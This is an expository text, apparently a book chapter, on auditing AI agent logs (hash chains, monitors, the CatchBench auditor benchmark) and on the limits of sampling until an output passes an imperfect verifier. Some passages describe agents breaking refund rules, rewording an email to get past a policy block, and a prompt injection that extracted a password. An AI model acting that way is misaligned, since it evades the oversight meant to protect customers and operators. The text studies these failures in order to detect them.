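Some bad actions will get past every earlier check, and an auditor then has to work from the log. Suppose the shop's agent refunded $120 for the headphones in two payments of $60, and the customer complains that only half the money arrived. The auditor may want to know whether the run failed, which step went wrong, what kind of mistake it was, and whether the agent broke a rule.

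Whether an agent followed the rules and whether it got the right result are separate questions. An agent that skips the manager's approval breaks a rule even if the customer was owed the money, and an agent that follows every rule can still refund the wrong order. A failure may also be hard to notice. A conventional program often stops with an error message, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong result.

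### What each question needs from the log

To detect a failure, the auditor needs the customer's request and the final result, which for a refund includes the payment company's confirmation. To find the faulty step, the auditor also needs the arguments and results of every call, and some indication of which earlier results each step relied on. Identifying the cause further requires the feedback the agent received, because repeating a mistake after a warning is a different fault from making one without a warning. Checking whether the agent followed a rule requires the facts the rule refers to.

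Many logs leave out details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but not the query or the data it returned. In another example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or one reworded to get around a block.

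Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on a rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or the rule is undecidable, meaning that the log doesn't show whether the agent complied. They prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry. If the shop's log never includes delivery dates, for example, the 30-day rule is undecidable for every refund, no matter how many other events the log contains.

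### "No violation found" is weaker than "compliance shown"

An auditor can prove that the agent broke the approval rule by producing one authentic record of a $120 refund and a complete list of the manager's approvals that doesn't include it. Proving that the agent never broke the rule is harder, because a forbidden refund might be missing from the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) concludes that a claim of compliance needs independent records that would have included any violation.

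An audit by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, keeps this distinction. They examined 359 runs of retail tasks from τ²-Bench, a successor to tau-bench, and checked five rules:

- The order's status must allow the requested operation.
- A replacement list must match the original in length, and a modification must actually change the item.
- The agent can't return or exchange more items than the order contains.
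- A replacement must be an available variant of the same product.
- A refund must go to the original payment method or to the owner's gift card.

The last rule fixes the gap in Agent-C's version, which accepted any gift card. For each call, the monitor uses only facts that an earlier tool result has confirmed, and if a fact is missing, the verdict stays "unknown". The verdict for the product variant rule stayed "unknown" in 12 runs. A program that treated missing evidence as a pass would have reported those runs as compliant.

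The audit found violations in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones. Checking only whether runs succeeded would have missed those 21. In five of them, the shop's software never rejected the request that broke the policy, so its own checks didn't fully enforce the policy.

A violation also doesn't show why a run failed. In one task, a customer wanted to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of boots, and preferred the exchange if both weren't possible. One agent submitted the return first, which changed the order's status, so the shop's software rejected the exchange. Another made the exchange first, and its later return request was rejected. Both agents broke the rule about order status, but only the second got the customer the exchange she preferred.

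Huang and colleagues derived the five rules by studying the 94 failures and then applied them to the same runs. The violation rate is therefore higher among failures partly because the rules were based on those failures, and the figures can't be used to predict how often new runs will break the rules. An independent program reproduced all 1,575 of the monitor's decisions, which is good evidence that the monitor applied the rules as written.

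### Matching the log against the world

The log may be wrong, so an auditor should compare it with what happened. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a two-way test. Every change in the world during the run must have a matching log entry for an action that the system approved and executed successfully, and every such entry must have a matching change.

The test compares the type of operation and its target. Let $D$ be the collection of observed changes and $S$ the collection of logged actions, with repeats counted separately. The run passes if

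$$D = S$$

For the headphones, the log contains two refunds on order 4417. If the payment company's records also contain two, the run passes. If they contain three, the run fails because one refund has no log entry. The test doesn't show whether the agent bypassed the approval system, someone deleted the entry, or an employee issued a refund by hand.

Suppose instead that the second refund went to order 4471:

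$$D = \{(\text{refund}, 4417),\ (\text{refund}, 4471)\}$$

$$S = \{(\text{refund}, 4417),\ (\text{refund}, 4417)\}$$

The log and the payment records disagree in both directions. The refund on order 4471 has no log entry, and the second refund logged for order 4417 has no matching payment. The missing payment would explain why the customer received only half her money. If the second payment had failed but been logged as successful, the only mismatch would be the logged refund without a payment.

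Metere proves that a passing run contains none of four faults: an action that bypassed approval, an invented log entry, a silent failure logged as a success, and an action on the wrong target. But the test compares only the operation and target of each action, not its contents. If the log contains an approved refund of $60 and the payment company paid $600, the run still passes. The shop could fix this by also comparing amounts, but comparing the wording of emails would be harder. The test also can't detect an agent that reads private data without changing anything, or show that an approval was justified. The split refund, for example, passes if the system approved and paid both halves.

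In 27,000 simulated runs, the test caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. This is expected, because the simulation planted exactly the four faults that the test is guaranteed to catch. Metere works at the company behind the software. In practice, the difficulty will probably be getting a complete record of $D$. A payment company can list its refunds, but no single organization has a list of everything an agent did on the internet.

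### Why a signed log can still be incomplete

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log afterwards. Tamper-evident logs make such edits detectable, usually with a hash, a short value that a program computes from some data and that changes if the data changes. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the idea of linking records by their hashes goes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. If $e_i$ is the $i$th entry, its hash also covers the hash of the previous entry:

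$$h_i = H(e_i,\, h_{i-1})$$

If someone changes entry 5 from $600 to $60, its hash no longer matches the value used in entry 6, and the chain breaks there. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the operator should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that can erase the encrypted contents of old entries while leaving the chain intact, so a chain doesn't have to keep private data forever.

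If a log is digitally signed, anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly these entries. This doesn't make the entries true. If the agent's software records a refund that never happened, the false entry will still have a valid signature. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that a hash stored on a blockchain can show that a record existed and hasn't changed, but not that anyone authorized the action or that the record is accurate.

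A signature also doesn't show that the log is complete, because an event that never entered the log leaves no broken link in the hash chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes one such logging system, excludes completeness from the system's goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain over it exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

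The system also has to protect each log entry as it writes it. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log later can't show that nobody altered it before it was signed. Protecting entries immediately needn't be slow. They report that Aegis, a tool some of them developed, checks a call and writes a signed, chained record in a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes having the service that receives a request sign a receipt for it. If the payment company issues receipts, the shop's software can't hide a refund by leaving it out of its own log. But whoever stores the receipts could withhold some, and a service that doesn't take part issues none. An empty set of receipts may mean that the agent did nothing, or that it used a service that doesn't issue them.

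### CatchBench: audits before, during and after a run

An auditor has to interpret even a complete log. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well automated auditors do this, and compares them with auditors that work before or during a run. An audit can do badly because of its evidence or its method, so the benchmark gives all auditors the same evidence at each stage. It contains 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs, and scores 72 entrants, from simple rules to eleven language models.

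Before a run, the auditor receives an agent's task or role and its permissions, and identifies which permissions the agent doesn't need. During the run, the auditor predicts whether the run will fail, based on the first part of the trace. Afterwards, it receives the whole trace and determines whether the run failed or, in a separate test, finds the faulty step. The detection tests use SWE-Gym, a collection of software-engineering tasks, and tau-bench. The faulty-step test uses failed runs from Who&When, a dataset in which people marked the decisive mistake.

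| Stage and task | Records | Measure | Trivial baseline | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: find unneeded permissions | 1,187 configurations | F1 | 0.601 | 0.695 |
| During: predict failure from first quarter | 376 SWE-Gym runs | AUC | 0.483 | 0.813 |
| During: predict failure from first quarter | 660 tau-bench runs | AUC | 0.498 | 0.642 |
| After: detect failure | 376 SWE-Gym runs | AUC | 0.483 | 0.828 |
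| After: detect failure | 660 tau-bench runs | AUC | 0.498 | 0.665 |
| After: find the faulty step | 126 Who&When runs | Share correct | 0.119 | 0.452 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The SWE-Gym detection result leaves out one detector that scored 0.850 once but averaged 0.774 over 20 random starts. Because the tasks and measures differ, the table doesn't show whether auditing gets easier as a run proceeds.

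The permission audits did only slightly better than flagging everything. About 43% of the permissions were unneeded, so an auditor that flags all of them has a precision of 0.43 and finds every unneeded one. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is then

$$\frac{2 \times 0.43 \times 1}{0.43 + 1} \approx 0.601$$

A scanner that combined five rules scored 0.654, and the language model Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.695. The model found 84% of the unneeded permissions, but about four in ten of its flags were wrong.

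### A perfect score for reading the order

Zhao and colleagues collected the configurations from six sources, and in one of them a tool's position in the list showed whether it was needed. In the configurations drawn from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the program that assembled each list put the tool the user needed first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that accepts the first tool and flags the rest, without using the tools' names, found all 510 unneeded permissions in this source with no false alarms.

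The same rule scored only 0.446 on configurations from CrewAI, a framework for building agents, and 0.106 on workflows from n8n, an automation tool. Llama scored 0.990 on the InjecAgent configurations, but a rule with no understanding of permissions scored higher, so that result is weak evidence of Llama's judgement. This problem would not have been visible in an average across the six sources.

The leading auditors beat flagging everything by a clearer margin on the CrewAI configurations (0.518 to 0.388) and the n8n configurations (0.528 to 0.154). But a permission in these sources counted as unneeded only if two language models agreed that it was, and the two agreed less consistently there than on the third source labelled this way. The strongest evidence that permission audits are useful therefore comes from the sources with the least reliable labels.

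Zhao and colleagues also found a mistake in their own software. It had discarded five of Llama's replies because a tool's name didn't exactly match the original list, and had counted each as if Llama had flagged nothing. One of the five concerned a server with 622 tools. Excluding these cases raised Llama's score from 0.659 to 0.695.

### Why failures were easier to detect in SWE-Gym

The detectors may score much higher on SWE-Gym than on tau-bench more because of run length than because they identify what went wrong. They use the number, types and arrangement of steps, not the text, and failed SWE-Gym runs tend to be shorter. A model that used only a run's size, fitted with a flexible curve, scored 0.824, about the same as the leading detector. Size predicts failure much less well in tau-bench.

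How researchers account for size can change their conclusions. On SWE-Gym, adding information about which steps depended on which seemed to raise the score by 0.147 when the comparison model treated the effect of size as linear. When the model used the flexible curve instead, the change was −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. On tau-bench, the same information added about 0.045 with both methods.

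The early-warning scores also call for caution, because the benchmark defines the first quarter as a fraction of the finished run. The number of steps in that quarter therefore reveals the run's total length, which a live monitor wouldn't know. Seeing the rest of the run helped these detectors very little. When given the full run instead of the first quarter, the leading model's score rose from 0.813 to 0.819 on SWE-Gym and from 0.642 to 0.665 on tau-bench.

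Tau-bench labels each run a success or failure by comparing its final database with the correct one. An auditor who can make that comparison doesn't need a detector that infers failure from the shape of the run. These detectors are more useful where no such check exists.

### Which step was at fault?

Blaming a single step requires a definition of fault. Under a common counterfactual definition, a step is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would have turned failure into success. When several steps qualify, researchers often choose the earliest. *DeFA* (2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting wrong count. In the human label, the faulty step is 16, though the wrong answer doesn't appear until step 19, which only passes on the earlier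 mistake.

CatchBench uses 126 of the 184 failed runs in the original Who&When dataset, the ones that came from automatically generated agent teams. GPT-5.5 named the marked step in 57 of these (45.2%). Random guessing would find about 15, and the strongest method without a language model found about 27. Several other models scored too close to GPT-5.5 for the benchmark to establish which is most accurate.

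Newer models still often miss the marked step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%, and each changed its answer for several runs when the researchers repeated the test. Both were more useful for producing a shortlist, since the marked step was among their top three choices in 76% to 79% of runs. Some misses may be due to missing evidence, because the researchers limited each step to 1,500 characters, which removed text from about a quarter of the steps.

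Longer runs are harder to diagnose. *FALAT* (2026) describes a system that traces dependencies between steps. The system found the marked step in 46.0% of the automatically generated runs but only 29.1% of the 58 runs from a hand-built team of agents. The hand-built team's runs are typically about three times as long. The system identified the right agent in 68% of the automatically generated runs and 73% of the hand-built team's runs. That may be enough to decide which component to investigate, but not what to change in it.

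*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that these labels are expensive and often ambiguous, because choosing the decisive step can take considerable expertise. Who&When Pro, a newer dataset that *ReCast* (2026) uses, avoids some of this by starting with successful runs. Its creators inserted an error into each run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs, each with a known faulty step and one of 18 types of error. The cause is much clearer than in a run that failed naturally, but inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make, and the insertion can leave traces that make them easier to find. When Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real runs, a simple consistency check found every fault in one of their two sets. They did not treat results from either set as evidence about the auditors.

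Logs may not reveal why a run failed. Huang and colleagues had AI agents review 500 failed runs from four benchmarks for five patterns, such as repeating an unsuccessful repair or stopping with a known problem unresolved. The reviewers found at least one of these patterns in 224 runs and only other problems in 129. They couldn't assess the remaining 147 from the available evidence. A mistake that appears in the logs may also have had no effect on the outcome. In 16 of the 23 cases where an agent repeatedly misused a tool, it later recovered.

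### When part of the log is missing

An agent's output often ends up in an email or report with no record of how the agent produced it. Nian and colleagues tested a method they had developed earlier for recovering some of that information. As each agent writes, the system uses a secret key to slightly alter the agent's word choices, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the keys can later use these patterns to estimate which agent wrote each passage.

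In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. With all agent identifiers removed, it scored between 21.5% and 24.5% on a separate measure of agent attribution. The comparison methods scored at most 4.2%, but even 24.5% is far too low for assigning blame in a dispute.

The method also works only if the developers install it before the run. It can suggest who wrote a sentence, but not which tools the agents called or whether anyone approved a refund. If an approval left no trace, later analysis can't recover it.

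### What a review can still change

A system that saves snapshots, as Caper does, can undo a change to a file by itself, but it can't take back a payment. To recover the misdirected refund, the shop would have to ask the payment company or the customer who received it to return the money. The log identifies the payment, and comparing the log with the payment company's records can show whether other refunds also went to the wrong customer.

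Reviewers can also establish who or what was responsible for an action if the log connects each action to whoever requested it. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. If the log contains only the final call, the second agent looks solely responsible. The shop needs a record of the whole chain to decide whether to fix the agent, replace the add-on or change who can approve refunds.

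The log may also show that a rule is missing. After finding the two $60 refunds, the shop could apply its $100 limit to the total refunded on each order. It should test the new rule on runs that went well, because a rule written in response to one failure can easily be too broad. Huang and colleagues had to narrow one of their five rules after confirming that the policy allowed customers to exchange an item for an identical one.

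Finally, the shop can turn the failed run into a test by saving the customer's request and the order's state before the agent acted. Metere recommends running tests for known faults whenever developers change the system. A second test should include two legitimate $60 refunds on different orders, to check whether the shop's new rule blocks them.

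## How much does sampling until an output passes improve the result?

When an output fails a check, the simplest response is to discard it and draw another. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. John von Neumann described it in 1951 as a way to generate random numbers with a chosen distribution. To pick a random point in a circle, for example, a program can pick random points in the square around it and discard any that land outside the circle. The remaining points cover the circle evenly, because discarding the others doesn't change the relative chances of the points inside.

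With a language model, the square is everything the model might write and the circle is the correct outputs. Let $p$ be the chance that one sample is correct. If the check is perfect, the system returns a particular correct output $x$ with probability

$$P(x \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(x)}{p}$$

Filtering removes the wrong outputs but keeps the relative frequencies of the right ones. If a model writes correct bubble sorts three times as often as correct merge sorts, a test that checks only whether the list is sorted will pass both in the same ratio.

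The system always makes one try. With probability $1-p$ that try fails, and the system then needs $E$ more on average, where $E$ is the expected number of tries. So $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, which gives $E = 1/p$, or 5 tries when $p = 0.2$ and 100 when $p = 0.01$. The actual number varies a lot. Even with $p = 0.2$, the first ten samples all fail 11% of the time. The probability that at least one of $N$ samples is correct, called the coverage, is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.2$, it reaches 99% at 20 samples.

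With a perfect check, the success rate equals that coverage. A sound verifier that rejects some correct outputs, such as a proof checker with a time limit, only lengthens the search, to an average of $1/(\tau p)$ tries. These formulas assume that every sample is fresh and independent. A later section covers models that revise a failed output using information about what went wrong.

### When the check makes mistakes

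Most verifiers accept some wrong outputs, and then more samples can't fix everything. A sample is correct and passes with probability $a = \tau p$. It is wrong and passes with probability $f(1-p)$. The chance that it passes at all is therefore

$$s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

Suppose the system stops at the first pass. It succeeds on try $k$ if the first $k-1$ samples fail the check and the next one is correct and passes, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}a$. Adding this up over $N$ tries gives

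$$\text{success} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds if the system draws all $N$ samples and picks at random among those that pass. The term in large brackets is the probability that at least one sample passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the precision of acceptance. It doesn't depend on $N$, so drawing more samples can't raise the result above it.

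The table shows what happens with a verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones.

| $p$ | $N$ | Coverage | Returns a correct output | Returns a wrong output | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 67% | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 99% | 69% | 31% | under 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5% | 3.6% | 40% | 56% |
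| 0.01 | 20 | 18% | 7.5% | 82% | 10% |

Sampling until an output passes raises the success rate on the easier task from 18% to at most 69%. On the harder task it reaches at most 8%, and the main effect of drawing 20 samples is that the system usually returns a wrong answer instead of no answer.

An $f$ of 0.1 is optimistic for many LLM judges. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports an LLM verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With those rates and $p = 0.2$, the ceiling would be 38%. In the same review, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, which would put the ceiling at 88%. AceMath-7B-RM would need about 7 samples per accepted answer, compared with about 2 for the LLM verifier. When extra samples take little compute, a stricter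 verifier is usually better, because the system can replace a correct answer it rejects but cannot detect a wrong answer it accepts. However, the 2.0% figure came from artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

### Why hard tasks suffer most

With the verifier in the table, a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by $\tau/f = 9$ on both tasks. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4 on the easier task, but only from 1:99 to 1:11 on the harder one.

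When a batch mixes easy and hard tasks, outputs that pass on later tries are also less likely to be correct. Suppose half of the tasks have $p = 0.2$ and half have $p = 0.01$, and the system can't tell which are which. Of the outputs that pass on the first try, 51% are correct. Most of the easy tasks soon produce a passing output and drop out, so later tries increasingly go to hard tasks. Only 38% of the outputs that first pass on the sixth try are correct, and only 12% of those that first pass on the twentieth.

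In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They used HumanEval's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set of tests to determine which passing programs were correct. The share of returned programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts.

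Weaker models' passing programs were also wrong more often. For several models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched it even with unlimited sampling. These models are old now, but the same limit applies whenever a strong model's single attempts are right more often than a weak model's accepted outputs.

Iyengar found that the tests had a higher $f$ for strong models than for weak ones. HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's passes can still be more reliable, because it makes fewer mistakes. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and the tests accept every correct program, then about 3% of the strong model's passes are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Anyone who switches to a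 better generator should therefore measure $f$ again. If the verifier gives scores, adjusting the threshold may be enough to offset the increase in $f$. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

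### Taking the highest score instead of any pass

If a verifier produces scores, the system can also use best-of-N, which means drawing $N$ outputs and submitting the one with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) trained a model to score solutions to grade-school math problems and used the scores to choose among many samples. Best-of-N became a standard way to use extra computation on an answer.

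As $N$ grows, best-of-N selects outputs with scores closer to the top of the range. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the highest scores, whereas accepting any pass gives the share among all outputs above the threshold. In the easier task in the table, 18% of samples are correct and pass, and 8% are wrong and pass. Suppose a third of those correct samples, or 6% of all samples, get the top score. If another 0.5% of all samples are wrong and get the top score, best-of-N approaches 92%, well above the 69% ceiling for accepting any pass. If 6% are wrong and get it, because the verifier gives its top score to one persuasive mistake, the limit is 50%.

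Choosing the answer with the highest score can help or hurt. Iyengar examined scores from Weaver, which combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right on 86% to 93% of problems, depending on $N$, while a random choice among answers that LLM judges accepted was right on about 81%. On the science questions in GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, worse than relying on a single judge call.

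Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, compared best-of-N with rejection sampling when the same scores drive both. Making the threshold stricter lowers $\tau$ and $f$ together. If $\tau/f$ approaches some value $m$ as the threshold approaches the top of the range, both methods have the same limit:

$$\frac{mp}{mp + (1-p)}$$

Dorner and colleagues prove that for well-behaved scores, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-$N$ for the same average number of samples. With the pass/fail check from the table and no cap on tries, rejection sampling uses $1/s$, or about 3.8 samples on average, and returns a correct output 69% of the time. Best-of-4 is correct only 49% of the time, because it sometimes draws more samples after one has passed and sometimes stops after all four fail. Best-of-$N$ has the practical advantage that a system can generate all $N$ outputs at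 the same time and the number of samples is fixed in advance, while rejection sampling may run for a long time on a hard problem.

Performance with a few samples is a poor guide to the limit reached with many. In one of Dorner and colleagues' experiments, several verifiers chose among a small Qwen model's answers to a school mathematics question. They performed almost identically up to three samples and then diverged. The result depends mostly on whether the verifier can reject ordinary mistakes when there are few samples, but on how it scores the most convincing mistakes when there are many.

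### Coverage of 98%, success of 43%

Iyengar's study, published in October 2026, tests the success formula on outputs that other researchers had released. It covers seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and software engineering, with outputs from 26 models and results from 175 agent systems. The data include 10,000 samples from each of several models for each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. For competitive programming problems, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against both the public tests, which acted as the verifier, and the full test set.

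On the MATH problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98%, meaning that at least one sample was correct for 98% of the problems. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, levelled off near 43%. It needs no separate verifier, but it works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. When a wrong answer is more common, drawing more samples makes majority voting more likely to pick it.

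The same data show why average accuracy is a poor predictor of how much extra tries help. Llama's average accuracy was 27% per try. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give a coverage of 96%. The actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, but would have added about 5 if their failures were independent. All 175 agent systems tested on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 issues.

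### More judges, same mistakes

If one check leaves too many errors, a developer might require each output to pass several. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that each check multiplies the odds that an accepted output is correct by its own $\tau/f$, provided that the checks' errors are independent among correct outputs and among wrong ones. Two independent checks like the one in the table would raise the odds on the easier task from 1:4 to 81:4, so 95% of accepted outputs would be correct. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, 69% would be correct, the same as with one check.

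LLM judges are somewhere in between, and often close to the bad end. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

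$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%, although identifying the best judge requires labelled examples.

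Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed a lot on a third of the items. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore reflect ambiguous sentences. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that compare pairs of responses. Ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Varying the model family, prompt style or random seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

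Extra judge calls can even make acceptance less reliable. Let $\tau_k$ and $f_k$ be the acceptance rates when a majority of $k$ calls decides. Iyengar proves that, on a given task, $k$ calls lower the precision ceiling relative to one call exactly when

$$\frac{f_k}{f_1} > \frac{\tau_k}{\tau_1}$$

Suppose that 60% of wrong answers are persuasive and each has a 75% chance of being accepted in a single judge call, while the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A majority vote over many calls accepts all of the persuasive ones and none of the others, so $f$ rises to 60%. If the judge always accepts the same 90% of correct answers and always rejects the rest, voting leaves $\tau$ at 90%, and with $p = 0.4$ the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If each correct answer is instead accepted in 60% of calls, voting raises $\tau$ from 60% to 100%,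 and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the increase in $f$.

Repeated calls to real judges had different effects on Iyengar's two benchmarks. On MATH-500, where at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, using nine calls instead of one raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct ones by 3%. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, but overall success barely changed because the falls and rises were small. On GPQA, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. With 64 samples per question, this added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate.

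### Regenerating until enough checkers approve

Voting and resampling also work together. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, describe a system in which $n$ copies of a checker vote on each answer. If fewer than $k$ approve, the model writes a new answer and the vote starts again. When each checker approves a given answer with probability $q$, the answer gets through with probability

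$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$$

Using the average $q$ for correct answers gives the whole panel's $\tau$, and using the average for wrong answers gives its $f$. If a check costs $c$ times as much as an answer, the average cost per accepted answer is $(1 + nc)/s$.

Watts and Sokol tried this on two deliberately difficult requests. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, at about 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the other, an attacker's message got an older chatbot to reveal a password in 22% of trial runs, compared with 3.2% of accepted replies. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formula produces its predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% only with a threshold of three. A threshold of three also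 fits the number of answers the system had to regenerate in the mathematics test. With a threshold of four, the formula would have predicted about 4% and 0.4%.

The formula treats votes as independent once the answer is fixed. That is reasonable for repeated random calls to one model, because a mistake the model often approves will have a high $q$. Its weaker assumption is that one average $q$ can represent all wrong answers, since the most persuasive ones are approved far more often than average. When Watts and Sokol estimated a separate approval rate for every sampled answer, the predicted failure rates rose to 17.2% and 4.2%.

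In theory, more votes and stricter thresholds can make failures as rare as anyone likes, and each tenfold reduction adds roughly the same amount to the cost. Watts and Sokol estimate that reaching one failure in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer in the mathematics example. The proof assumes that checkers approve some good answer more often than any bad one. Watts and Sokol sampled only 100 answers to that problem, so a wrong answer that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly be missing from their data. If every checker approves that answer, no number of votes will remove it, and stricter thresholds will make it a larger share of what gets through. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that a good answer will have the highest approval rate when there are so many possible answers.

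### Choosing how many samples to pay for

Developers often choose the number of samples, $N$, by plotting accuracy against $N$ and stopping where the curve flattens. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied 185 such curves and found that the median one came within about 3 percentage points of its best value by ten samples. The remaining differences are small enough to arise by chance, so which point is highest is partly luck. With 100 questions and up to 64 samples per question, 6,400 answers are enough to draw the curve. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the whole curve is accurate to within 3 points, a standard method needs 192,000 answers, while Sarkar and Baichoo's method needed 79,133.

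Iyengar's method, SPLIT, predicts success from a pilot instead of measuring the whole curve. The developer draws perhaps 32 samples on each of a few dozen tasks, labels every answer as right or wrong and records the verifier's verdicts. SPLIT uses these results to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the verifier errs and how strongly errors are correlated. It then applies the success formula to every combination of models, sample counts and judge calls that the budget allows, and picks the one with the highest predicted success.

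On tasks outside the pilot, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule that Iyengar tried fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one setting. For instance, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH with a simulated verifier, because small budgets couldn't cover even one sample from that model. Three samples from a smaller model solved 36% of the problems on the same budget.

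How strict the check should be also depends on the number of attempts allowed. An agent in the study resolved 32.5% of SWE-bench issues in a single attempt. Submitting its patch only if an LLM verifier scored it at least 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there were no others to submit instead. SPLIT used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

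The pilot is small compared with the thousands of samples per task that it helps to plan, but it can still require a lot of labelling. The MATH experiment needed 2,048 labelled answers per model, which is easy with an answer key but would take a person days for customer-service replies. The pilot also has to resemble later use. When Iyengar made a forecast from the oldest of the 175 agent systems, it badly underestimated what the newer ones could do. The formula also assumes that samples within a task are independent, so near-duplicate answers could make a large $N$ look more useful than it is.

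When many tasks are waiting, the order of attempts also matters. A system that works on each task until something passes may use its whole budget on one it can't solve. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proposes trying each task once, removing those that pass and sending the rest to the back of the queue. A failure is evidence that a task is hard, so the next attempt is usually better spent on another task. The paper proves that this order solves the most tasks on average for any budget, provided attempts are independent and difficulty isn't known in advance. The advantage persists with an imperfect verifier as long as $\tau$ is greater than $f$. However, this order doesn't make late passes more trustworthy, because they still come mostly from hard tasks.

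### When returning nothing is better

SPLIT's measure of success counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. For a refund, handing the customer to an employee is usually much better than paying the wrong person. Suppose a correct output is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and abstaining is worth 0. Submitting an output that has passed is then worthwhile only if

$$\text{precision} > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

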